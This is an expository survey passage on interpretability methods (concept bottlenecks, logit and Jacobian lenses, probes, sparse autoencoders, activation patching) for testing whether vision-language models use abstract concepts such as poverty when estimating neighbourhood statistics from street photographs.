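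Human judgments could provide a measure of a high-level concept that is independent of the model under test. In *Do You Know Your Neighborhood?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of 110,988 street photographs from 56 cities, in which people had compared pairs of photographs and chosen the one that looked wealthier. They trained a network to classify places as impoverished, middle or affluent, and it agreed with the categories derived from these votes 82% of the time. The votes are a useful starting point for such a measure, but the result is weak evidence about predicting income because people judged how wealthy a place looked, not how much its residents earned.

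### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Some networks have a middle level by design. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a set of named concepts and then derives its answer from them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines such a model as two functions:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and ŷ is the answer. Because f receives only the concepts, the image can affect the answer only through them. If the concepts were signs of poverty and commercial activity, the network would have to predict the answer from those signs, which is the last step of the multi-level hypothesis. The regression in *CityLens* has the same form, with low-level features in place of concepts.

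These models often fail to work as intended, because a score for a concept can contain more than the concept. Suppose two districts show equally few signs of poverty, but the network recognises one of them as San Francisco and gives it a 2.1 instead of a 2.4. The second function can learn that 2.1 goes with a high share of graduates. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes one form of it, task leakage, as

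I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells us about another. The predicted concept Ĉᵢ is more informative about the answer Y than the true concept Cᵢ is. In another form, the score for one concept contains information about other concepts.

Leakage can be measured if the true concepts are known. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible predictor that has only the true concepts:

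Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor from true concepts, 0)

If the best predictor using the listed features gets 70% right and the model gets 78%, at least 8 percentage points must come from something other than those features. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a related test. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least correlated with the answer. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts does better, those concepts leak information about the answer that the true concepts don't contain.

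This matters for any experiment in which a vision-language model rates its own concepts. A rating of poverty could predict the model's estimate very well because both reflect the city it has recognised. The 13 low-level scores could have the same problem, since a model that rates a street as rich might also give its trees higher scores. One remedy is the hard concept bottleneck, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. It reduces each concept to a yes or no before predicting the answer. This would remove small differences in score, such as between 2.1 and 2.4, but also the difference between some poverty and a great deal of it. A combination of yes-or-no answers can still identify a city.

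### Separating the scene from the place

A model can get a fairly high R² just by recognising the city. For example, one city might have two districts with graduate shares of 0.2 and 0.4, and another might have two with shares of 0.4 and 0.6. A model that always predicts the city's average (0.3 or 0.5) would have an R² of 0.5, although it can't tell districts in the same city apart.

This concern applies to *CityLens*. Liu and colleagues report that untrained estimates were often close to city-wide averages. Results were generally poor, but direct estimates of house prices had an R² consistently above 0.2, while trained predictions from the feature lists reached 0.243 at best. Only the direct prompt named the city, so knowledge of typical prices could explain much of the direct estimates' success with house prices.

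When each city is scored separately, predictions can't score well just by matching the city's average. Liu and colleagues scored GDP predictions this way, using Gemma-3-12B's ratings for 100 districts in each of 13 cities. R² was above 0.43 in Shanghai, San Francisco and São Paulo, but near zero or negative in Mumbai and Moscow. So the listed features do distinguish richer districts from poorer ones in some cities.

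Another control is to test a predictor in cities it was not trained on. In *CityRiSE*, Liu and colleagues trained on ten cities and tested on seven others. For the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, Fan and colleagues' list-based method scored 0.210 on new districts in the training cities and −0.517 in the other cities. UrbanVLP fell from 0.510 to −0.265. Both methods may have relied on recognising the training cities, but the same features may also mean different things in different places. Many bicycles could indicate students in one city and low incomes in another. The drops are therefore evidence against a universal rule linking features to education, but they do not show whether the predictors recognised the cities.

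*CityRiSE* is a vision-language model that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, encouraging it to use knowledge of places. They trained it to name the city in a photograph and rewarded it for mentioning the location in its reasoning, so that it could draw on the city's typical values. It scored 0.603 on bachelor's degrees in familiar cities, 0.583 without satellite images and 0.157 without street photographs. The street photographs clearly matter, but because of this training the model may use them partly to identify the city.

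Removing the city's name from the prompt does not solve the problem, since models can often recognise the city anyway. It would also remove more place knowledge for Nairobi than for London, because accuracy in *AI Sees Your Location* was 12.5% lower in less developed regions and 17.0% lower in sparsely populated ones. Changing the name, or keeping it and swapping the images as Tan did, is more informative. A stricter test would swap in photographs from another district of the same city. A model that relied on the city's average would then give the same estimate. The estimate would change if the model relied on what the photographs show, but also if it recognised individual neighbourhoods.

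### Models that answer without the image

The simplest control is to remove the images. Liu and colleagues did this by asking Llama 4 Maverick to estimate house prices from only the address and coordinates. It often refused and sometimes suggested looking at local housing websites. With images it answered, and its estimates improved steadily as the number of street photographs rose from 1 to 20. But we can't tell from a refusal how good an estimate the model could have made without the photographs.

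The wording of the prompt can strongly affect the results. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and they described the missing images as confidently as real ones. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. So a model that does badly when asked to guess without an image may still be relying on prior knowledge when it answers as if it had one.

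But such figures need a baseline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered 46% of 4,751 questions correctly without the image. The share was 61% on multiple-choice questions, but it would have been 70% if all five models had guessed at random. It was only 17.5% on open-ended questions other than yes/no ones. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six models answered 40 to 69% of basic questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9% without it. Whether a model needs the image depends on the questions.

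*CityLens* requires a numerical answer, so a model can't guess from a list of options, but it can guess a typical value. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that without images, models sometimes gave the same answer every time and scored well because that answer was common. A model predicting a district's income or education could similarly do well by always giving the city's average. The score from that guess is therefore a better baseline than zero.

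A model can also register the relevant detail in an image and still not use it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied this with 197 pairs of images. Each pair had an original and a version edited to change a count, such as by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the original images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 originals, it gave the same answer after the edit.

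The models often represented the correct count internally even when they gave the familiar answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to read the count from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. When the model gave the familiar answer, a probe at some intermediate layer assigned more than 50% probability to the correct count in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar count.

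The researchers then used activation patching, which replaces hidden states from one run with those from another to see whether the answer changes. In the 3B model, they inserted the hidden state from the run with the edited image into the run with the original. This had little effect in early and middle layers. At layer 27, the average shift towards the new count rose from 0.067 to 0.223 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), almost entirely because of that layer's attention step.

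Zhou and colleagues also blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. Depending on the model, between 28.7% and 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every step. On a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were still right 93.3% of the time. An unchanged answer can be justified if the blurred image retains enough evidence, and a yes/no answer can stay the same by chance. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model used the relevant details.

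These findings suggest a second reason, besides the missing labels, why ratings of street features can be more useful than the same model's direct estimates. A model asked about sidewalks has to report them, but when it is asked for the share of graduates, what it registered about the sidewalks may have little influence on an answer that stays close to the city's average. Counting legs is a special case, because almost every ostrich has two, whereas the share of graduates in a district is not so certain. Blurring the street photographs in *CityLens* could show how much its estimates depend on detail. Mild blur would hide broken windows and litter but preserve the layout of the street, so estimates based on the condition of buildings should change at much lower levels of blur than those based on overall image statistics.

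## Reading concepts from the model's internal states

If the multi-level hypothesis is right, a judgment such as "signs of poverty" should be present in the hidden states before the model writes its estimate, even when it answers with only a number. But a hidden state in Gemma-3-4B is a list of 2,560 unlabeled numbers. To find a concept in it, researchers either compare the state with words the model knows or train a second, much smaller program on many hidden states.

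### Comparing hidden states with words

The simplest method is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020 for text-only models. A decoder finds the likeliest next tokens by comparing the final hidden state with an output vector for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer l:

score(w) = u(w) · h(i, l)

Here u(w) is the output vector of the word w, and h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i. The formulas in this section omit a step in which models first rescale the state. If "tree" gets the highest score at the position of a patch of leaves, the state there resembles one that would lead the model to write "tree".

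In 2024, Neo and colleagues tried this on LLaVA 1.5 with 170 photographs that each contained a large object. In the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% of the positions covering the object yielded its name. The best layer was usually late, averaging 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%. Because they picked the best layer separately for each photograph, no fixed layer could have done better on average.

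Some of the words were more specific than the object's name. For a patterned sweater, late layers yielded fragments such as "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross". So concrete details were readable near the end of the network, whether or not they had been readable earlier.

The low percentages could mean that few visual tokens contain anything a word could describe, or that the logit lens is a poor way to find it. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *LatentLens*. They ran almost three million short descriptions, such as "the door of a pickup truck", through the language model and stored the words' hidden states at eight layers. For each visual token, they looked up the five stored states closest to it in direction. They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five corresponding words fitted that part of the image, and its judgments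 matched those of human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

LatentLens gave a fitting word for 68% of visual tokens on average across 15 models, compared with 24% for the logit lens. It also did better than the logit lens on all six ready-made models tested, but it gave a fitting word for only about a third of visual tokens in two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. One weakness of the logit lens is that it tends to find the word that would come next. For a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

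When visual tokens entered the decoder, the stored states most similar to them usually came from its middle layers, such as the 8th or 16th. The visual tokens were already in a form that text reaches only after several layers, so a concept that is readable in the decoder's first layer may already be quite abstract.

Nine of the models combined one of three vision encoders with one of three language models, and only the connector between them was new. One of the encoders, DINOv2, had learned from images alone, but its visual tokens were about as readable as the others. Captions still mattered in training the connector. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share of readable tokens fell by 34 percentage points. The words researchers find may therefore depend on what the captions mentioned, and captions mention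 objects such as trees more often than abstract ideas such as poverty.

### Concrete and abstract words at each layer

Krojer and colleagues also sorted the fitting words into three groups. Concrete words name something visible in that part of the image, abstract words describe something related but not literally visible, and global words name something elsewhere in the image. If the decoder progressed steadily from concrete features to abstract concepts, the share of abstract words should rise with depth.

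In the nine models, the shares of concrete, abstract and global words stayed much the same from layer to layer. Concrete words made up 70 to 75% on average, and abstract and global words 11 to 15% each. The exception was Qwen2-VL-7B, an off-the-shelf model, where the concrete share fell slightly in the last layers, to 62%, while the abstract share rose. Krojer and colleagues suggest that its decoder may have learned some abstraction in training. The decoders in the nine models could not have done so, because their weights stayed frozen.

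This is the most direct test so far of whether models progress steadily from simple visual features to abstract concepts, but it provides little evidence about judgments like "signs of poverty". The most common abstract words were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which describe how a photograph is composed. The method also analyzes only one visual token at a time. If the decoder forms a judgment about a district from ten photographs, that judgment may exist only at later positions in the text.

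### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works best near the output, because it assumes that "tree" corresponds to the same direction at every layer. The Jacobian lens drops this assumption. It measures how a small change in an intermediate state changes the final state, and uses that effect to translate intermediate states into final ones. Wes Gurnee and colleagues developed it for language models in 2026. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extended it to the vision encoder and connector.

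For layer l, the translation is a table of numbers, the averaged Jacobian:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

Each entry gives the average change in one number of the final state when one number of the intermediate state increases slightly. Huang and Wang add up the effects on the text positions and average over starting positions and example questions. For a layer in the vision encoder, they trace the effect through the connector and the whole decoder, so they can compare all parts of the model using the same vocabulary. The score of a word is then

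score(w) = u(w) · J(l) (h − m)

where m is the average state over a set of ordinary photographs.

To see what J does, suppose that hidden states have only two numbers. At layer 8, the model represents a tree as (1, 0), but the output vector for "tree" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives a score of 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 and misses the tree. If later layers turn the first number into the second, J converts (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the score becomes 1. (Here m is zero.)

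Without subtracting m, words such as "photo" and "image" scored highest for almost every picture. For the average state over all visual tokens in one late decoder layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, the subtraction raised the share of pictures whose main object was named among the ten highest-scoring words from 0.8% to 69.5%. When Huang and Wang instead took each word's highest score at any single position, the subtraction lowered the share from 6.3% to 1.6%. A concept that seems absent may therefore become readable after a small change of method.

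### Object names rise, fall and rise again

Huang and Wang traced object names through the network using 128 pictures of 32 kinds of object, without asking the model a question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the names became more readable towards the end of the encoder and stayed readable through the connector. They became less readable at the start of the decoder, but in later layers they were more readable than in the encoder.

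The dip appeared in only some of the nine models, which came from three families. These included the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL. In the Gemma 3 models, names were also easier to read in later decoder layers than in the encoder. In the small version of DeepSeek-VL2, names remained hard to read throughout. In the full version, they became readable but then much harder to read in the last few layers.

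They also made maps by scoring words for each image patch separately. At encoder layer 18, the best label for a plant pot on a desk was "cup". By layer 25 it was "plant", which fit better but was no more abstract. Colour words matched their objects fairly well, with "yellow" on a banana and "red" on an apple, while words for materials such as glass and ceramic were more scattered.

A second experiment tested whether the question affects which concepts are readable. For each of 100 scenes, Huang and Wang chose three visible objects and wrote a question about each one, identifying it by colour, position or surroundings rather than name. They examined the hidden state just before the answer. A scene passed at a given layer if the requested object's name outranked the other two for all three questions. With random rankings, one scene in 27 would pass. If the question had no effect on the ranking,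 none would, because the same object would rank first every time.

The pass rate was close to zero in early decoder layers and rose sharply in later ones. A model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone, for instance when asked what lies next to a knife and fork, so Huang and Wang repeated the test with a plain grey image. The rise was then much smaller, so most of the effect depended on the original image. All nine models showed a late rise, as did the probes that Song and colleagues trained to detect which object a question was about.

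One picture showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. A question about the left object made "cup" more readable than "book". It also made "blue" more readable across many of the later layers, although it didn't ask about colour. This resembles the first step of the multi-level hypothesis, but a cup is visible, and selecting it is easier than choosing "signs of poverty" as a guide to education.

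These results are evidence against the idea that concepts become more abstract with each layer. Object names were most readable in late decoder layers, where we would expect mainly abstract concepts if that idea were right. The dip at the start of the decoder is weaker evidence, because it may come from the method. LatentLens found fitting words for most visual tokens in the first decoder layers of many models, though it tested different models. The Jacobian lens also uses a single average translation per layer, which may fit early layers poorly. Huang and Wang cite a modified version that revealed some concepts in earlier layers of language models.

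Even the late rise may partly reflect the decoder preparing to turn its states into words. Huang and Wang call the late layers a "workspace", after a theory of human consciousness, but they set its boundaries by hand, partly from these same curves. The rise's position inside those boundaries is therefore not independent evidence that a workspace exists.

However, the multi-level hypothesis doesn't require concepts to become easy to read in order from simple to abstract. For example, the model's representation of broken windows can become easier to read even after the model has used it to judge poverty.

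### What image and question positions contribute

Reading visual tokens alone could miss a judgment if the model moves the relevant information to text positions. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, estimated how much information about the answer is available at each kind of position. They averaged the hidden states of the image tokens (V) and of the question tokens (L) at every layer, and divided their information about the answer Y into four parts:

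I(V, L; Y) = R + U(V) + U(L) + S

R is redundant information, which either source provides on its own. U(V) is unique to the image tokens and U(L) to the question tokens. S is synergistic information, which is available only from both together. The image tokens alone therefore provide R + U(V).

Synergy, the least familiar of these, is information that two sources provide only in combination. Suppose a photograph shows two houses, one of them damaged, and we are asked whether a particular one is damaged. We can't answer from the photograph alone, because we don't know which house the question is about, or from the question alone, because we don't know which house is damaged. We can answer with both, so if all the possibilities are equally likely, all the information about the answer is synergistic.

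In LLaVA-1.5-7B, on six types of question about photographs, the information unique to the image tokens was highest in the first layers, then declined. The information unique to the question tokens dipped around layer 13, rose steeply from about layer 19, and made up 82% of the total on average by the last layer. LLaVA-1.6-7B gave almost the same result. The abstract gives synergy as below 2%, but the paper's average values, 1.28 out of 22.28 bits, give about 6%.

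Question tokens can take in visual information through attention, and that information is then attributed to the question tokens, so the 82% doesn't show that the model mostly ignored the photographs. The decline at the image tokens is also compatible with the late rise in object names, because an image token can still yield "tree" when everything it contains about the answer is also in the question tokens.

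To test whether visual information had moved to the question tokens, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from image to question tokens in every layer of LLaVA-1.6. The information unique to the question tokens shrank slightly for three types of question, as we might expect, but grew for the other three, by 7.7% for questions about spatial relations. They interpret the growth as compensation by the model, but it could also mean that much of the measured information came from the wording of the question or from errors in the estimates. Wu and colleagues warn against taking the absolute values literally, and 22 bits would indeed be enough to pick one answer from over four million.

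The study does not distinguish simple features such as windows from abstract concepts such as poverty, so it can't test the multi-level hypothesis. But it gives a practical reason to look for a judgment of poverty in the question tokens and the position just before the answer, as well as in the visual tokens.

### An abstract rating in the last layers

Image quality is a closer parallel to poverty because a rating such as "poor" depends on several visible properties, including blur and colour. In *Building Reasonable Inference for Vision-Language Models in Blind Image Quality Assessment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a model that describes these properties and then rates the photograph. They applied the logit lens to the rating, starting at layer 30 of 32.

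For one photograph, the most likely word at layer 30 was "poor", but the model's output was "good". When the same photograph was run again, the output could change to "poor". The photograph's quality score in the dataset was 0.416 on a scale where 1 is best, so neither word was clearly wrong.

The answer probably switched between layers because "poor" and "good" were close competitors throughout and small differences decided between them. The two words are equally abstract, so the switch is not a step from a feature to a concept. Because Li and colleagues decoded only the last layers, we can't tell where the rating first became readable or whether blur was readable before it.

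They also found that when the model rated a photograph, it attended strongly to five particular image tokens and little to the description it had just written. They then trained the model in two stages, first to describe photographs and then to rate them from descriptions alone. The share of inconsistent ratings on one set of photographs fell from 22.0% to 12.4%. This fits their view that the original model made little use of its own descriptions, although attention weights alone don't show what an answer depends on. The original model could still have used blur internally without relying on the sentence about blur.

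### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe doesn't need the concept to have a name in the model's vocabulary. Researchers collect hidden states from photographs with known labels, such as "broken windows" or "no broken windows", and train a small classifier on them while leaving the model unchanged. A common form is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the hidden state, p is the estimated probability that the label applies, and the training sets the weights w and the constant b. By training a separate probe for each layer, researchers can see where the label becomes readable.

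A probe can learn to predict a label even if the model has no corresponding concept. With 2,560 weights, it can usually sort 500 training photographs perfectly, even with random labels. Testing the probe on new photographs shows whether it has only memorised the labels. Using photographs from new cities also guards against a probe that merely recognises the city.

The difficulty is greater for high-level concepts. Suppose the hidden state contains separate records of broken windows, x₁ = w₁ · h, and litter, x₂ = w₂ · h. A probe trained on human ratings of poverty can simply learn the weights

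w = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂

and its result will be a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. This is a good measure of poverty, but the probe did the combining. A model that uses only separate cues would pass the test just as well as one with a concept of poverty. One check is to train probes on arbitrary combinations of features, such as bicycles plus sky. If they do as well as the poverty probe, its success is no sign that the model itself combines windows and litter.

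Sparse autoencoders avoid choosing the concept in advance. They are small networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few recurring patterns:

h ≈ b + Σ zₖdₖ

Each dₖ is a pattern, and zₖ is its strength in this state. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, much like the penalty on weights in the *CityLens* regression, so most strengths are zero. Researchers then look at the inputs in which a pattern is strongest and name it. In a vision-language model, they might find a pattern that is strong for run-down streets in many cities, without having looked for one.

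Naming the patterns is the weak point, because people can find a theme in almost any set of examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had random weights and had never been trained. The resulting patterns scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as patterns from trained models. A label such as "run-down street" is therefore poor evidence of a concept, unless the pattern also identifies new run-down streets and does so better than patterns from an untrained network.

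### Readable but unused, and used but unnamed

A model can contain a concept that has no effect on its answer. When Neo and colleagues gave a model a photograph of apples, they found numbers in its internal states at some background positions, possibly a count of the apples. Replacing those visual tokens with an average token didn't change the model's description. The extra leg in Zhou and colleagues' ostrich pictures is a similar case. To find out whether a concept affects the answer, researchers have to change the concept and check whether the answer changes, as Huang and Wang went on to do.

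A readout can also miss a concept that doesn't match a single word. Huang and Wang found that the state for a Canadian flag contained a strong component for "maple", although the word ranked only 116th in the readout. "Signs of poverty" may be spread over words such as "slum", "decay" and "cheap", or over visual patterns that no word describes well. Even if "poor" scores highly for a street photograph, it could refer to the residents' income or to the quality of the picture.

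None of these experiments looked for "poverty" or "infrastructure quality" layer by layer. They mostly tracked objects, colours and short answers, and the image quality ratings come closest to a judgment about a district. Anyone who looks for these concepts with *CityLens* prompts will need a grey-image control like Huang and Wang's. In their example about a skateboarding move, the correct word "grind" ranked ninth in the whole vocabulary when the model had only the question and a blank image. A city's name and the phrase "neighbourhood condition" could similarly make "poverty" readable before the model has processed any street images.

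## Changing internal states to see whether the concepts are used

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept that can be read from its hidden states by changing those states while the model runs. If a model relies on "signs of poverty" to estimate the share of graduates, weakening that concept in its hidden states should raise the estimate for the same photographs.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, the most common way to change internal states, copies hidden states from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the researcher enters the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied state was enough to change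 the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

With images, researchers can also damage the input and then repair it piece by piece. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds so much random noise to the visual tokens that the model can only guess, then restores one component to its value from the undamaged run. The measure is Δ, the score of the correct answer minus the score of an incorrect one:

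indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

total effect = Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted)

If Δ is 4 with the clean image, 0 with the noise and 3 after the repair, restoring the component recovers three quarters of the image's total effect.

The result can depend heavily on which positions researchers patch. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on images that conflict with what the models have learned. Patching only the last position, the usual choice in language models, left 90 to 98% of answers unchanged. Patching every position at the same layer switched 60 to 84% of answers from what the image showed to what prior knowledge suggested. Patching only the text positions switched at most 2%. So if patching the last position in a *CityLens* run didn't change the model's estimate, that would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept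 of poverty.

Patching a whole hidden state also changes too much to test a single concept. The state from an image of a run-down street contains information about the litter, the trees and possibly the city, along with any judgment of poverty. To test whether the model uses that judgment, researchers have to replace only the part of the state that represents it.

### Replacing Canada with Australia

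Huang and Wang did this with national flags. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B the flag of Canada and asked for the capital of the flag's country, and the model answered "Ottawa". If it first identified the country and then recalled the capital, changing the country inside the model should change the answer. They therefore ran the model on Australia's flag with the same question, and used part of the resulting hidden state:

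h′ = (I − P) h(Canada) + P h(Australia)

P is a projection, which keeps the part of a state that lies along chosen directions and discards the rest. I − P keeps the part that P discards. Suppose a state has three numbers and only the first represents the country. If the state is (5, 2, 7) for Canada and (1, 3, 4) for Australia, the edited state is (1, 2, 7). The same idea applies in the real model, although the directions don't line up with single numbers.

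With the edited states, the model answered "Canberra".

Success depended on how Huang and Wang chose the directions. The Jacobian lens gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary, so one option was to use the directions for the country's names, such as "Canada", "canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese name. The other was to start from the difference between the hidden state for one country and the average for other countries. They picked the word direction that best matched this difference, subtracted what it explained, and repeated this on the remainder. This could select related words, such as "maple", as well as names.

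Replacing the component changed nearly every answer about which country a flag represents, regardless of the set of directions used. For capitals, five directions per country chosen by the matching procedure redirected nearly every answer, while the broadest set of word forms, with about eight per country, redirected fewer than half. In the Canadian example, swapping only the strengths of "Canada" and "Australia" changed the named country but left the capital as "Ottawa". Suppressing only the direction for the word "poverty" could likewise fail to change a model's answers, even if the model relies on the concept.

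This is the closest demonstration so far of a vision-language model using an intermediate concept. The edit targeted the country, but the question was about something else, and the model combined the two. The same kind of edit also changed answers to other questions. Replacing Ireland with Tunisia changed the answer for the capital from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and for the currency code from "EUR" to "TND". It produced the intended answer to four of six such questions, but not for the internet domain or the calling code. In 51 pairs of countries, the larger sets redirected most answers, though calling codes remained less reliable. So the model seems to store the country once and use it for several purposes. A concept of poverty would be reused in the same way, rather than the model adding up cues separately for each indicator.

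The edits also worked on longer chains. Replacing Canada with Greece changed the model's answer for the region containing the capital from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". In 40 such cases, editing the components for both the country and its capital redirected more answers than editing the country alone. Some edits produced wrong answers. When Huang and Wang replaced Denmark with Jamaica, the model's answer for the capital's airport code changed from "CPH" to "SIN", which belongs to Singapore, instead of "KIN".

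One weakness is that the replaced component might contain part of the answer. Huang and Wang edited every decoder layer, and in the late layers of the run with Australia's flag, the hidden state presumably already represents "Canberra". They excluded the words for the capitals when selecting directions, but the directions for "Australia" and "Canberra" may overlap. When they edited only a few neighbouring layers, early edits rarely worked, and success rose mainly in the later layers. The model may use the country only in those layers, or the late edits may partly insert the answer. Editing only the layers before the capital can be read from the hidden state would help distinguish these explanations.

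The experiment also tests only half of the multi-level hypothesis, the step from a concept to an answer. It doesn't test the step from red bars and a maple leaf to "Canada". The place-recognition account also proposes that the model identifies a place in order to recall a fact about it.

### Edits that create their own effect

Editing a model's internal state can change its answer even if the model doesn't normally use the edited information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a very small network, and the problem is easy to reproduce with street photographs.

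Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, p and q. p records whether a street looks poor, but later layers don't use it. q is always 0 for ordinary photographs, but if it rose, later layers would lower the estimated share of graduates. A poor street gives (1, 0) and a wealthy one gives (0, 0). A researcher copies the component along a direction that mixes p and q equally from the poor street's state to the wealthy one's. The edited state is (0.5, 0.5). Since q is no longer 0, the estimate falls, and it looks as if the model relies on its record of poverty. But copying the whole state gives (1, 0), and the estimate doesn't change.

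For this reason, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use whole-state patching as the reference in *Whose Effect Is It?* They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the example, the perpendicular direction gives (0.5, −0.5), which raises the estimate as much as the mixed direction lowers it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state shifts the answer in the opposite direction.

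When researchers train a direction to change a model's answer as much as possible, patching it often changes the answer more than replacing the whole input would. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching one trained direction moved the judgment of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

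Huang and Wang's directions are less vulnerable because they chose them to reconstruct hidden states rather than to maximise the change in the answer. In the tests with several questions and longer chains, they also replaced whole states. This produced the intended answer every time, so the partial edits in those tests never succeeded where the whole state failed. But they counted answers, which cannot show whether an edit pushed an answer further than the whole state would have.

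The mixture of two states can also be unlike anything the model normally computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. They found such departures with three common editing methods. Some are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others could activate pathways that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. A state that is part Canada and part Australia could be harmless or could activate such pathways.

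Looking at the edited state is a poor way to tell these cases apart. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models, designed to stay inactive on every ordinary test sentence. They trained directions to change the models' choice between "he" and "she". With the three kinds of route that were easiest to detect, 81 to 100% of the successful edits depended mostly on the planted routes. The distance from the edited state to the nearest ordinary one was worse than chance at identifying these edits. A better check was to keep the activity of later units within its usual range and see how much of the effect remained, but this often missed routes in which every unit stayed within its range.

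The problem seems to be rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in a test that excluded the directions most likely to carry the real information. These were all language models, so we don't know how often the problem occurs with photographs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Redirecting an answer shows that a component can affect it, but not that the model needed the component for its original answer. Huang and Wang tested this by comparing each flag with a plain grey image. They kept only the cases in which the model named the right capital with the flag and a wrong one with the grey image. In simplified notation, the tests for each case are:

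N = Y(I) · [1 − Y(I; Ph ← Ph̄)]

S = [1 − Y(Ī)] · Y(Ī; Ph̄ ← Ph)

I is the flag, Ī is the grey image, and h and h̄ are the corresponding hidden states. Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the arrow means replacement. N is 1 if the model gets the capital wrong after its country component is replaced with the grey image's, so the component was necessary. S is 1 if inserting the flag's country component into the run with the grey image produces the right capital, so the component was sufficient in that setting.

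With 35 directions per country, the component was sufficient in about 85% of cases, but both necessary and sufficient in only 15%. Even the sets of 25 and 35 directions disrupted only a small minority of the original answers, and the word forms disrupted almost none. When Huang and Wang instead replaced the component for the capital itself, all three sets chosen by matching restored nearly every answer, and necessity was higher with every set than it had been for the country component.

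The low necessity could mean that the model has backup routes from the flag to the capital, such as linking the maple leaf directly to "Ottawa". Or the 35 directions might cover only part of the model's information about the country, leaving enough to find the capital. Liu and Chen also mention self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for an edit. In all these cases, the test would understate how much the model relies on the concept.

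Suppose a model has two internal representations of poverty, and either is enough to lower its estimate of the share of graduates. Removing just one would not change the estimate, but removing both would raise it. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses only separate visual cues.

Replacement may be less affected by this problem than removal. Replacing five directions changed the answer from Ottawa to Canberra in nearly every case, while removing 35 usually left the original answer unchanged. Perhaps the remaining information about Canada is enough to produce the original answer unless information about Australia is also present. A test of the multi-level hypothesis should therefore try both deleting the judgment that a district is poor and replacing it with the judgment that it is wealthy.

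Backup routes may matter more in larger models, because necessity fell with model size in all three families that Huang and Wang tested. Sufficiency rose with size in Gemma and DeepSeek but fell in Qwen.

### Circuit tracing in Gemma-3-4B

The flag experiment started from a concept the researchers had chosen. Yang and colleagues instead tried to map the steps by which Gemma-3-4B gets from an image to a word, including the step from visual details to a concept.

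For each of the 34 decoder layers, they trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer's feed-forward step with a small number of active patterns:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and output ≈ W₂z + b₂

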